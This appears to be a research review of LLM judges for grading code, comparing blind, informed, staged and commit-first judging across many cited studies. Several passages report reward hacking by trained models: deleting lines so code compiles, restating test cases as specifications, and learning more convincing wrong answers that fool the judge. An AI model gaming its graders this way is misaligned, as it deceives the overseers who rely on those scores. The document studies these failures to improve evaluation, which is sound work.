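With 128 attempts per problem, the judge gives nearly the same scores to the original model and to two versions that mostly write code that can't run. Those versions might have differed from the original in other ways, so Fetanat also added one extra bracket to nearly all of the original model's answers. The judge's acceptance rate for those answers fell from 84.1% to 60.2%, when it should have fallen to zero.

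The gap between the judge and the tests overstates how lenient the judge was, because some of the tests were unfair. For 257 of the problems, the prompt omits the function name that the tests call. When Fetanat supplied the names and generated new answers, the original model's success rate with 128 attempts on those problems rose from 12.45% to 79.38%. The judge is also an old model now, and it had no room to reason before answering. It still should not have approved code that doesn't parse, although a newer judge with room to reason might do better.

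This is good evidence against relying on a reading judge for correctness, even one with a reference answer. It is weaker evidence against using one to rate style. An extra bracket makes a program useless but hardly changes how readable it is, so a readability rating that ignored the bracket could still be sound. Fetanat recommends reporting the result of a syntax check beside the judge's score, which can be done without showing the judge that result. Discarding approvals of invalid code cut the judge's one-attempt score for the last model in the table from 68.10% to 27.59%.

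A judge's preference can still depend on whether code seems correct when the program output is hidden. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared developers' choices between pieces of code with those of 13 judges that couldn't run the code. For completions suggested inside an editor, the judges gave more weight than the developers did to whether the code would work, and less to its clarity. A judge's preference may therefore depend partly on its own guess about correctness, and showing it the output would at least give it the facts. Across the study's three kinds of task, even the best judges' agreement with developers was only 6 to 18 points above chance. Missing output can't be the main reason for this disagreement, though, because the developers were often choosing between short suggestions by eye too.

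### Explaining why a program failed

Some questions arise only once the judge knows the outcome, such as why a coding agent submitted wrong code after checking it. Hamdi and colleagues studied this in agents writing finite-element programs, which simulate physical behaviour such as the bending of a plate under load. Three judges, given the reference implementation and evaluation results, labelled the weaknesses in the agents' own checks. The most common were tests that covered too few situations (73.1% of the 249 failed submissions) and checks too general to establish that the numbers were right (70.3%).

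In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol tested its solver only on a cube aligned with the coordinate axes. Every test passed, but the solver then failed the evaluation on a distorted mesh. Seeing that failure helps the judge identify the missing test. Without it, the judge would see a plausible program with passing tests, and would have to find the error before it could explain why the agent missed it.

Research on failure attribution also starts from a known failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) defines the problem as finding the decisive mistake in a run that has already failed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tests judges with and without the correct final answer, but in both cases the judges are explaining a failure.

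Rating style doesn't depend on test results in this way. A judge can decide whether the names in answer A are informative before anyone runs a test, and the results can't make those names more or less informative. So although the finite-element set-up is a sensible way to diagnose failures, it is a poor precedent for rating code quality.

Knowing the outcome carries a risk even in diagnosis, because a judge told that a program failed can nearly always think of another test that the agent should have written. Hamdi and colleagues didn't apply the same procedure to successful submissions, so it is unclear how many of those would also have received the label for inadequate coverage. The task was also hard for the judges. All three chose exactly the same labels in only 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model settled the rest.

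### Program output and the bare verdict

An evaluator can show the judge test results as a full log or as just the word "FAIL". With a log, the judge can work out what happened, decide whether it matters for the criterion being judged, and conclude that the test itself was wrong. If the judge sees only "FAIL", it has nothing to interpret and can only accept the verdict or ignore it.

Seeing the error message rather than just "FAIL" matters most when the program didn't cause the failure. In AutoCodeArena, a second benchmark by Zhuo and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares each model's programs with GPT-4.1's on 600 prompts. The judge's instructions, unlike those in BigCodeReward, include rules for interpreting the runs. The judge must not treat a warning as an error. If one program failed because of a limitation of the test environment, such as a missing package, the judge must not penalise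 it and has to assess the code by reading it. If both programs failed, the judge compares the answers without relying on the runs. It needs the error message to follow these rules, because "FAIL" would be the same for a missing package and a serious bug.

Program output usually reveals whether a test passed, so a judge that reads it may let a failure affect its other ratings, just as it might with a bare verdict. An evaluator could reduce this risk by reporting what the program did without grading it. For the fifth `median` test, the judge might receive "list before the call: [3, 1, 2]; list after the call: [1, 2, 3]", with no expected value and no mention of failure. It would still have to decide whether reordering the list was a fault. Hamdi and colleagues did nearly the opposite, which suited their purpose. They told the judges which inputs the evaluation used and whether the results matched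 the reference, but left out the raw output values.

There are good reasons to give the judge the output rather than only the verdict, but none of these experiments compared the two, so they don't measure how much difference the choice makes.

### Which qualities need the output

For `median`, the usefulness of output depends on the criterion, and the log of the five tests is often the wrong output:

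| Criterion | Useful output | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Names and layout | None | Nothing: A's `l` and `t` are uninformative whether or not the tests pass |
| Documentation | The list before and after a call | B's description doesn't mention that the function reorders the list |
| Error messages | A run on a list that contains a word | Both functions stop with Python's own message about comparing a word with a number |
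| Efficiency | A timed run on a long list | A makes about ten billion comparisons for 100,000 numbers |
| Usability of the web page | A recording of someone using it | With B, the user's numbers may change order on the screen |

The existing log would help a judge assess the documentation, and it contains some sign of the trouble on the web page. It would not show how slow A is, because all five tests use short lists, or what happens when a list contains a word, because no test includes one. An evaluator who wants a judge to rate these qualities has to run the program specifically to test them.

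A capable judge could also work out most of the table from the code, since `median` is only a few lines long and the effect of `values.sort()` is well known. This is harder when a program is large or draws on a screen, so the case for showing output is strongest for large programs and interactive ones. The case is weak for judging names and layout in a program of any size, because the judge can see them in the code.

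## The case for keeping the judge blind

Advocates of blind judging argue that showing the judge the test result makes its rating less useful, even if it makes the rating more accurate. The pipeline already has the test result, so the judge is worth running only if it adds information about qualities the tests don't measure or mistakes in the tests. A judge that has seen the result may only repeat it.

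Suppose the `median` task came with only its first four tests. Answer B would pass them all, even though it reorders the caller's list. A judge that sees only the task and the code might flag `values.sort()`, which would reveal the gap in the tests. A judge that has also seen "Tests: PASS" can still flag the line, but the result gives it a reason not to. If it approves B, nobody can tell whether it checked the code or relied on the test result.

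### More accurate but less useful

Suppose the tests give the wrong verdict on 100 of 1,000 answers, and a blind judge is wrong about correctness 20% of the time, whether or not the tests are right. The judge would disagree with 80 of the 100 wrong verdicts and 180 of the 900 right ones. A person would have to review all 260 disagreements to find those 80 test errors.

Now suppose the judge sees the program's verdict, adopts it half the time, and otherwise judges as before. Its error rate falls from 20% to 15%, so it would look better in a comparison with human labels. But it now contradicts only 40 of the program's 100 wrong verdicts, so 60 go unnoticed instead of 20.

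The example makes the blind judge look better than it is by assuming that its mistakes are unrelated to mistakes in the tests. An ambiguous task can mislead the judge and the test writer in the same way. The argument for blinding is also stronger for the bare pass/fail verdict than for the full log, which a judge may need in order to recognize a faulty test.

### Comparing only answers that pass

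*Diffs vs. Whole Files* (Andrejev, 2026) contains a good example of a blind protocol. Andrejev tested whether small models edit code better when they rewrite a whole file or when they make a series of search-and-replace edits. Andrejev trained two models, with about 100 million and 500 million parameters, to use each method and tested all four versions on about 1,790 tasks each. The tasks used Flutter, a toolkit for building apps, and its language, Dart.

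The programmatic check was static analysis. Whole-file answers passed it 80.2% of the time for the smaller model and 90.0% for the larger, while edited answers passed 34.7% and 50.1%. GPT-4.1 then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it fulfilled the request, on correctness and on code quality. The judge saw the instruction, the original file and one finished file. It did not see the static analysis result or which model and method had produced the file.

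With pass rates so far apart, average ratings over all the answers would be a poor measure of quality, even from a blind judge. Suppose a judge ignores quality but is good at spotting failing code, and gives every passing file a 5 and every failing file a 2. The smaller model's whole-file answers would average 4.41 and its edited answers 3.04. That difference would come entirely from the pass rates. Among the passing files alone, both averages would be 5. Any gap among passing files must therefore come from something other than the pass/fail verdict.

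Andrejev made this comparison on tasks where the edits had gone smoothly and both methods had produced a file that passed. There were 390 such pairs for the smaller model and 688 for the larger:

| Model and criterion | Series of edits | Whole file | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller: fulfils the request | 3.44 | 3.89 | 0.45 |
| Smaller: correctness | 3.71 | 4.14 | 0.43 |
| Smaller: code quality | 3.96 | 4.46 | 0.50 |
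| Larger: fulfils the request | 4.36 | 4.72 | 0.36 |
| Larger: correctness | 4.36 | 4.75 | 0.39 |
| Larger: code quality | 4.52 | 4.82 | 0.30 |

All six differences are far too large to be due to chance. The judge distinguished between answers that static analysis treated as equal, so it added information the program could not supply. Both answers in each pair address the same task, so neither method could look better just by succeeding on easier tasks.

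The correctness rows, however, show that blinding did not separate the two measurements. A file can pass static analysis and still do the wrong thing, so answers with the same verdict can differ in correctness. The correctness ratings differ by about as much as the quality ratings, and the judge gave both in the same reply. The whole-file answers may have been both more correct and better written, or the judge may have noticed faulty behaviour and marked down the quality of the code because of it. Thorough tests in place of static analysis would have narrowed the possible explanations.

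Andrejev released all the ratings and analysis results, so other researchers could check whether the quality gap remains among pairs with equal correctness ratings. They would also need human ratings for comparison, which Andrejev did not collect. Andrejev estimates that lower pass rates explain about half of the gap between the methods and that lower quality explains the other half. This estimate is hard to interpret because pass rates and five-point ratings have no common unit.

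### What happens without the judge

Training experiments more directly measure what a judge adds, because researchers can remove the judge from the reward and see what the model learns. In *CCrepairBench*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to repair C++ code that would not compile. The compiler is the programmatic check, and a model can often satisfy it by deleting the lines that cause the error.

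In one study of code repair, the judge saw the broken code, the compiler's error message and the proposed repair. It classified the repair as a genuine fix, a trivial deletion, an excessive modification or an invalid fix. The error message came from the original code, so the judge had some program output but did not know whether the repair compiled. A repair earned 0.5 if the judge called it genuine and another 0.5 if it also compiled.

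| Version of the model | Repairs that compile | Genuine fixes, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| Trained with the judge and the compiler | 81.9% | 70.8% |
| Trained with no reward from the judge | 97.0% | 0.9% |

In the last row, 96% of the successful compilations came from trivial deletion. Ranked by compilation success alone, this model would be the best in the study, ahead of models nearly fifty times its size.

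The right-hand column comes from the judge's own classifications, so the rise to 70.8% may partly reflect a model learning to produce repairs that this judge rates well. That can't explain the fall to 0.9%, since deleted code is fairly easy to recognise. On a sample of 100 repairs, the judge agreed with the consensus of five experts (F1 of 0.602) about as well as the experts agreed with one another (0.592). Neither figure is high, which suggests that even people find it hard to tell a genuine fix from an excessive one.

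In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed the judges and the tests in turn. Their models write programs and formal specifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A specification states which outputs are correct without computing them. A worthless specification of `median` might only list the known test cases, such as [3, 1, 2] giving 2. It would pass all of them but leave the correct output for every other input undefined.

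One judge reads the problem, its constraints and the specification. To reject the specification, it has to quote the problem description and name a wrong output that the specification would allow. A second judge receives the constraints and compares the specification with an executable version. It has to give a counterexample if it rejects. Neither judge receives the test results. Another judge checks whether programs terminate and run fast enough. When Wang and colleagues built their dataset, it rejected 19.6% of the programs that had passed every test, because tests on small inputs don't expose slow code. This judge is meant to catch programs like Answer A, which uses a slow hand-written sort.

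The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the full reward and on reduced versions of it. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded after roughly similar amounts of training. AuXSpec-Test is the researchers' own benchmark, where an attempt must pass the tests and satisfy the judges to succeed. Verina is an outside benchmark that uses test cases and human-written specifications but no judge.

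| Reward (training problems seen) | AuXSpec-Test: specifications | AuXSpec-Test: programs | Verina: specifications | Verina: programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and judges (4,162) | 34.9 | 65.0 | 67.3 | 86.4 |
| Judges only (4,111) | 24.3 | 34.4 | 65.1 | 76.5 |
| Tests only (4,556) | 20.0 | 54.8 | 52.0 | 81.5 |

Without the judges, the model learned to restate the test cases as the specification. Specifications that described no real requirement rose from 1.9% of its benchmark answers at step 50 to 58.8% at step 150. By then, the reward accepted 84.7% of its specifications in training, but only 20.0% succeeded on the benchmark. The damage came late enough that anyone who had stopped the run after about 3,000 problems would have concluded that the judges weren't worth the money. At that point, the run without judges had scored 35.8% on specifications and 67.0% on programs, slightly better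 than the run with the full reward after 4,162 problems.

Removing the tests harmed the programs most. Early in training, the judges alone accepted 49.7% of programs, while the judges and tests together accepted 19.7%. On Verina, whose scores don't depend on the judges, removing the tests hardly changed the scores for specifications, while removing the judges lowered them by 15 points. The two kinds of grader catch different mistakes, as advocates of blind judging would expect.

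But neither experiment shows that the judges were useful because they were blind, since neither Sun and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues trained another model with a judge that knew the verdict for comparison. A judge that knew a repair had compiled could still have seen that half the function was missing.

Agreement between blind graders doesn't prove correctness either. When Wang and colleagues tried to prove that the two versions of each specification matched, they found errors in 31 of 3,037 problems that had already passed both the tests and the judges. Two of the researchers also reviewed 100 specifications that the trained models had written and the automatic evaluation had accepted. They couldn't see which model had written each one, what the judges had decided, or the results of further tests and proofs. They found mistakes in 10, and each mistake was a missing limit on what counts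 as a valid input. The reviewers presumably knew that every specification had been accepted, so they weren't blind to the overall verdict.

### Hiding the task, the rubric or the reasoning

Some evaluators hide more from the judge than the program's verdict. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for writing rubrics automatically, in which the judge sees only one criterion and the response, not the task. This works only if each criterion makes sense by itself. "Returns `None` for an empty list" would work, but "handles an empty list as requested" would not, because the judge can't know what the user requested. The rules for writing criteria also forbid any that depend on another criterion or its result.

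This gives the judge less information for guessing whether the whole answer is correct, though the function name `median` still reveals the task. The criteria may still reveal part of the correct answer, because the model that writes the rubric sees the task, sample responses and any material from experts. This happened in the medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues.

*Rubricon* also hides the rubric from a reviewer, for much the same reason that others hide the verdict from a judge. After the rubric is drafted, a model writes deliberately poor answers that the rubric might not penalise. A separate reviewer sees the task and one of these answers, but not the rubric, and lists the answer's defects. Another model then turns any defect that the rubric doesn't cover into a new criterion.

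Tkachenko and colleagues measured progress by correlating the rubric's ranking of responses with an expert-written rubric's ranking. The average correlation rose from 0.362 to 0.388 after this step, and to 0.395 after a similar search for omissions in good answers. Two earlier steps, which looked for gaps using discarded drafts and the task's explicit requirements, had not raised the average. A reviewer that doesn't know what the rubric covers may well be better at finding what it misses. But the steps also differ in other ways, and much of the gain may come from using poor answers.

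Evaluators can also do the reverse and hide signs of quality from a judge of correctness. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains models for systems that answer only when confident and leave other questions to a person. Each response contains the model's reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence between 0 and 1. On several benchmarks, a small judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, decides whether the answer is right. It sees the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, but not the reasoning, which the researchers withheld "to avoid potential biases".

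This judge sees a reference answer but not the reasoning, so fluent reasoning can't persuade it to accept a wrong answer. Leaving out the stated confidence is at least as important here, because the study measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If seeing a confidence of 0.95 made the judge more lenient, confidence would seem to predict correctness better than it does.

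Luo and colleagues did not test how much the judge's decisions would change if it saw the reasoning. A judge that never sees the reasoning will accept a correct answer that rests on an invalid argument, so an evaluator who also cares whether the reasoning is sound needs a separate call to rate it.

### When a blind judge guesses

A judge that isn't shown the verdict can still form its own view of whether the code works, as the judges studied by Mittal and colleagues apparently did. Critics of blind judging can reasonably argue that if this view will influence the style rating anyway, it should at least be correct.

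A simple model helps to separate the issues. Suppose a judge's readability rating is

r = q + λc

where q is the rating the code deserves for readability alone, c is the judge's estimate of the chance that the code is correct, and λ is how strongly that estimate affects the rating. Showing the verdict moves c towards 0 or 1. Hiding it leaves c as a guess, but does nothing to guarantee that λ is small.

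A blind judge's guess about correctness can also distort its ratings. Answer A is correct but looks clumsy, so the judge might suspect a bug and lower its readability rating further. Answer B fails but looks professional, so it would probably escape any penalty. Over many answers, the judge would favour code that looks correct. Showing the judge the program's verdict would prevent this error but risk counting B's failure twice, once in the program's check and again in the judge's rating.

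Defenders of blind judging usually reply that evaluators should reduce λ itself by leaving correctness out of the rubric and asking for one criterion per call. The judge then never has to state an opinion on correctness and can't carry it over from one rating to the next. Andrejev's protocol did neither. *Rubricon* uses a separate call for each criterion, but its rubrics include factual accuracy.

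Separate calls remove the earlier ratings from the prompt, but the bug is still in the code. A judge that detects `values.sort()` while rating B's names may still lower that rating. Leaving correctness out of the rubric could make this worse, because a judge with nowhere to record a bug might penalize it under another heading. An evaluator could instead ask for a correctness rating and discard it, but the judge would then have to make the guess that the evaluator wants to keep out of the other ratings.

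Some criteria also inherently overlap with correctness. Whether B's description is good documentation depends on what the code does to the caller's list, and a judge told to disregard behaviour would miss the omission. Maintainability overlaps too, because code that alters its caller's data is harder to build on safely.

The reply also removes one of the two original reasons for blinding. A judge that never rates correctness can't contradict the tests, so it can't expose a false pass or a false failure. An evaluator who wants both benefits needs at least two blind calls, one to judge correctness as a check on the tests and another to rate style. Dividing the judgment into more criteria quickly increases the number of calls. After one round of refinement, *Rubricon*'s rubrics averaged 26.7 criteria, and the judge checks each one three times, so a single response takes about 80 calls.

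None of the results described here measures λ, so they don't show how much of the problem separate calls remove. An evaluator could find out with little effort by using pairs of answers that differ only in a small bug. For `median`, one answer would be B, which reorders the caller's list by calling `values.sort()`, and the other would be B with `values = sorted(values)` instead, which leaves the list unchanged. The names and layout are the same in both, so if a blind judge consistently rates them lower in the faulty version, its own assessment of correctness is affecting the rating.

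## The case for judging in stages

A judge can record an initial assessment before it sees the reference answers and test results that might sway it. People who favour this arrangement argue that when a judge sees information matters more than whether it does. The evaluator gets the benefits of disclosure and can still check the judge's initial assessment.

Judging in stages has a precedent in forensic science. *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed that a DNA analyst should interpret the crime-scene sample and document the interpretation before seeing the suspect's profile. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) added limits on later changes to the interpretation and asked analysts to state how confident they were in their first reading. It acknowledges that documenting a change doesn't stop bias from causing it. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist,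 replied to Krane and colleagues that nobody knew how common the bias was, so nobody would know whether the procedure had helped.

### Committing to an answer before comparing

For correctness, the staged method is commit-first judging:

1. The judge reads the task and writes its own answer.
2. The pipeline stores that answer, and the judge can't change it.
3. The judge or a program compares the candidate's answer with the stored one.
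4. The pipeline accepts the candidate only if the two match.

In one version, the prompt includes the candidate's answer from the start, but the judge still has to write its own answer before making any comparison.

Matching is easy when the answer is a number, but two correct versions of `median` will rarely have the same text, so their behaviour has to be compared instead. A program could run both functions on the same lists, then compare the results and the state of the caller's list. The pipeline rejects answer B as a mismatch if the judge's own function uses `sorted(values)`, but accepts it if the judge also wrote `values.sort()`.

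The extra step is worth having because models often misjudge answers to problems they can solve. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *S2J* that models picked the wrong one of two answers on 14% to 37% of the problems they could solve. The researchers then trained a small judge to write its own solution before choosing, with half the reward for the solution and half for the choice. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 67.0% to 72.7%. When they rewarded only the choice, the gap between solving and judging shrank by less than half as much.

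*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also found, across 11 models and 21 tasks, that whether a model could answer a question was only weakly correlated with whether it judged other answers to that question correctly. The correlation rose by 0.35 on average when the judge received its own answer as a reference.

### A model that learns to convince its judge

The strongest evidence for commit-first judging comes from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026). A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school maths problems and judged its own answers without a reference. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. A program compared every final answer with the correct one. Neither the model nor the judge was given the results of this exact-match check, so the training could not adapt to it.

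On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed near 0.20. The model had learned to make mistakes that were more convincing, both to the judge and to other models. A panel that passed an answer only if judges from three model families all accepted it passed 44% of the wrong answers before this training and 65% after. When Zhou rewarded exact matches instead of the judge's approval, the judge's pass rate did not diverge from true accuracy.

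Zhou tried two remedies on 128 questions. The first told the judge to solve the problem independently and reject the answer if uncertain. The false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers accepted) was still 0.719. The second made the judge write down its own answer before comparing, and the pipeline accepted the candidate's answer only if the two matched. The rate fell to 0.012, which is about one answer in a set this small. The judge could see the candidate's answer both times, so hiding it can't explain the improvement.

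Zhou attributes the difference to the order of the steps. But the second remedy also replaced the judge's overall score with a strict match, which may matter just as much. The judge committed to the correct answer 97% of the time even when it could see the candidate, and after that the strict match prevented lenient grading.

In a separate replication with another model, Gemma-3-12B, training inflated the judge's pass rate in three of five runs. In two of those three, a Qwen3-4B judge accepted more than 60% of the wrong answers when it scored them directly, but 1% or less when it first solved the problems without seeing the answers. However, Zhou allowed the judge 256 tokens (word fragments) to score a visible answer and 2,048, with reasoning switched on, to solve a problem blind. Some of the improvement may come from letting the judge work at greater length.

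The accuracy of 0.20 is also artificially low, because Zhou told the model to answer without reasoning first. With reasoning allowed, base accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.88, and after training the judge overstated accuracy by only 9 to 13 points. A model that is usually right gives the judge few wrong answers to approve. The danger is greatest on tasks near the limit of what a model can do, which are also the tasks developers most want to train on.

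Commit-first judging also worked as a training reward. Zhou repeated the Qwen training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method stopped the deception but hardly changed the model's accuracy in maths.

### Why the error rate has a ceiling

Commit-first judging comes with a bound:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − s

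Here s is the judge's own accuracy on the questions the candidate got wrong. The judge accepts a wrong answer only if it has already committed to the same one, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes on these questions. It will usually accept far fewer, since a sum has many possible wrong answers and the judge's must match the candidate's.

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so the ceiling is 0.07. The observed rate of 0.012 is well below that, but the first remedy's rate of 0.719 is about ten times the ceiling. Zhou concludes that the judge took the answer in its supposedly independent working from the candidate.

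The questions a candidate gets wrong are probably harder than average, so using the judge's accuracy on a whole benchmark would make this bound look too low. An accuracy measured beforehand also applies only if the judge reaches its answer uninfluenced. The bound covers wrong answers that the judge accepts, but not right answers that it rejects. A judge that solves 60% of the questions could reject a large share of the right answers, because it rejects every right answer to a question it got wrong.

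It is also harder to apply to code, where an exact match is rarely possible. In another of Zhou's experiments, a judge chose among 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems. Zhou compared how often the judge approved its own choice with how often that choice passed hidden unit tests. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, the approval rate exceeded the pass rate by 38 points, or by 23 if the judge sketched an algorithm first. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, sketching first increased the gap from 59 points to 64, because most of the solutions the judge committed to were wrong.

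### When the judge commits to a mistake

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) examined this problem with a hybrid score. Half of the score was the share of visible unit tests a program passed, and half was a judge's rating. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small Python tasks in twelve rounds of eight, and the two highest-scoring solutions from each round became the starting point for the next. The judge was Claude Opus 4.8, set up as the documentation of a popular evaluation tool recommends. Hidden tests, which did not affect the search, measured whether each program was correct.

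Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote correct code for two of the tasks from the start, so there was nothing to find. These are the counts for the other two, out of 96 programs in each run:

| Task | Standard judge, two runs | Commit-first judge, two runs | Judge's own solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 | Correct |
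| Parse durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 | Wrong |

On the interval task, the winning program merged (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4), although they don't touch. Every program passed all the visible tests, so the first half of the score was the same for all of them, and a judge rating of 0.6 was enough to reach the threshold. The standard judge found the faulty line, described what it did, and gave it as a reason for a perfect rating. Having the judge commit first removed the problem. One more visible test, using those two intervals, would also have caught the bug without a judge.

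On the duration task, the judge's own parser accepted badly formed input, and programs with the same fault now matched it. In one run, the programs finished at 0.667 on the hidden tests, the same score as the judge's own solution, while the hybrid score was 0.99. The other run recovered to 0.958. Both runs had ended with fully correct programs under the standard judge, so committing first made the search worse both along the way and at the end. This is consistent with Zhou's bound, which offers no protection when the judge can't do the task.

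Gozel proposes checking beforehand whether the judge can solve the tasks itself. The judge attempts each task three times, and the hidden tests check its solutions. This took twelve calls and cost about 15 pence for Claude Opus 4.8, or 3 pence for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither model solved the duration task. Haiku solved the interval task all three times, and Opus only once. Haiku was also the better judge on that task. With the standard set-up, only 4 of 96 programs received a high score from Haiku but failed the hidden tests.

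The result for Opus is a reason to worry about relying on this check. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, yet committing to a solution first worked in both runs. In the runs where Gozel recorded the judge's solution, it happened to be correct. Because the judge commits only once per task, one wrong solution could have set the wrong standard for all 96 programs. Testing the solution the judge will use would be safer. An evaluator with good hidden tests could also add them to the programmatic check, but would then need new hidden tests to find out whether the search was exploiting the score.

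Four small tasks, only two of them informative, and two runs of each main comparison are enough to show that committing first may backfire, but not how often. The hidden tests also missed one of the sixteen deliberately broken programs Gozel checked them against. That program sorted the caller's list in place, as answer B does, and the tests missed it because the relevant one used a list that was already in order.

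### What evaluation software does by default

Gozel also examined 27 judge configurations from eight widely used evaluation frameworks, then excluded three for subjective tasks, where committing to an answer has no clear meaning. None of the other 24 used commit-first judging. Nine included an instruction to work through the problem step by step with the candidate answer already in the prompt, similar to the remedy that left Zhou's false-positive rate at 0.719. Gozel traced all nine to a single prompt by a typo that had been copied along with it.

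Thirteen of the 24 default templates give the judge a reference answer. Gozel doesn't count this as commit-first judging, because the judge still makes the only decision and nothing independent can contradict it. That definition is reasonable, but it makes the audit's findings look worse than they are. A reference that a person has checked guards against over-crediting. It is also a better standard than an answer the judge worked out alone, as the finance questions in *No Free Labels* showed. Committing first is most useful when no such reference exists. The audit also covers only default templates, which many teams will have changed. Gozel has an interest in the subject, as the founder of a planned company that assesses evaluators, but has published the tests and the records of every run.

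### Rating style in two stages

Readability has no correct answer, but a judge could still commit to a readability rating before seeing the test results. Nobody appears to have tested this. Zhou leaves open-ended work to future research, and Gozel's audit excluded subjective tasks.

For answer B, the judge would first see the task, the code and one criterion. It would give a rating, point to the lines that support it, and say how confident it is. In a second call, it would see the same material plus the test log. It could then change the rating, but only with a written reason that refers to the code and the criterion. The evaluator would keep both ratings and the reason. Suppose the records look like this:

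| Answer and criterion | First rating | After the test log | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, readability | 3 | 5 | All five tests pass |
| B, readability | 9 | 6 | One test fails |
| B, documentation | 8 | 5 | The description doesn't mention that the function reorders the list |

The change to B's documentation rating is legitimate, because the log helped the evaluator notice a real omission. The two changes to readability only repeat the test results, so the evaluator should keep the first readability ratings. With the hybrid formula used earlier for `median`, B leads on the first ratings, but A would lead by 0.85 to 0.74 on the revised ones. An evaluator who has kept both sets can see that the test results caused the reversal.

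Real reasons would be harder to sort. The judge might lower B's readability score because `values.sort()` "hides a side effect from the reader". That could be a fair point about readability or an excuse for marking down code that failed, and an evaluator couldn't tell which from a log. Dror and colleagues suggest treating changes to confident judgments with more suspicion, and perhaps having a second examiner review them blind. An evaluator could have a second judge review such changes in the same way.

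The second call must include the answer itself as well as the notes from the first. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, collected 24,000 judgments from two models on three sets of human preferences. In one procedure, a first call listed the evidence for and against two answers without picking a winner, and a second call chose between them from that list alone. Its choices matched people's 4 to 6 percentage points less often than those of a single call that listed the evidence and chose with the answers in view. They were also 8 to 10 points more likely to change when the answers swapped places. The procedure changed several things at once, but the most likely cause is that the second call couldn't see the answers, so it couldn't recover anything the list had left out.

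Having a judge write something before its verdict doesn't always help, either. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, judges' accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665 when they had to restate the source document before checking a summary, even though most of the restatements were faithful. Sun, Yu and colleagues had some success on subjective tasks, where their judge wrote its own response before comparing two others. Its accuracy on a benchmark of human preferences rose from 60.4% to 64.3% after training on a mixture of objective and subjective tasks. Two other judges of the same size, trained on different data and without this step, scored 64.8% and 65.2%.

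Another choice is whether to show the judge its own first rating when it rates an answer again. The judge needs to see that rating to explain why it changed it, but may then stay too close to it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) found that a visible earlier score pulls the next one towards it. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) avoids this problem by rating each answer in separate blind and informed passes. It disclosed other agents' responses and rated factual accuracy, but the design would suit test results equally well. The drawback is that the judge can't explain why its ratings changed. An evaluator who wants those explanations could show the judge its first rating and add a control in which it rates some answers a second time without new information. Any change in those ratings comes from the second look alone.

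The judge's guess about correctness may already have affected the first rating. Staging doesn't remove that influence, but it could help to measure it. In the model r = q + λc, learning the verdict changes only c, the judge's estimate of the chance that the code is correct. Suppose the judge rates B's readability at 9 and then puts that chance at 90%. If the log reduces the chance to zero and the rating falls to 6, λ is about 3 ÷ 0.9, or 3.3 points on a ten-point scale. Averaging over many answers and subtracting the average change in the control would give a usable estimate. The evaluator should ask for the judge's estimate of c only after the first rating, so that the question doesn't prompt the judge to consider correctness when rating.

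## Does a reference improve ratings of quality, or only of correctness?

A reference answer clearly helps a judge when only one answer can be right. A pipeline with a programmatic check mostly needs its judge for other work, so the reference also has to help on tasks with many acceptable answers and on qualitative criteria. These two often occur together, but not always. Many different summaries of a news article can be true to it, yet whether a summary is true to the article is a question of correctness. A judge may also rate how readable a `median` function is, which is a question of quality even though the function has only one right output for each list.

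A third answer to the `median` task shows what could go wrong:

```python
from statistics import median as library_median

def median(values):
    """Return the median of values, or None if the list is empty."""
    return library_median(values) if values else None
```

Answer C passes all five tests and is arguably more readable than the reference, which sorts a copy of the list and picks the middle. But C looks nothing like the reference. A judge that uses the reference to understand the task should rate C highly, but one that treats the reference as a template will mark C down.

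### A correct summary that misleads the judge

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* provides the clearest evidence on tasks with many acceptable answers. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on finding factual errors in 310 news summaries, in which human annotators had labelled 320 sentences as wrong and 312 as correct. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong sentences it flagged and the share of correct sentences it did not flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

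| What the judge saw besides the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| A reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| The article and a reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The judge in the third row is blind in the usual sense. The researchers instead use "blind" for the judge in the first row, which lacks the source article, but the article is part of the task because nobody can summarise it without reading it. Giving the third-row judge a correct, human-written reference summary cut its balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618.

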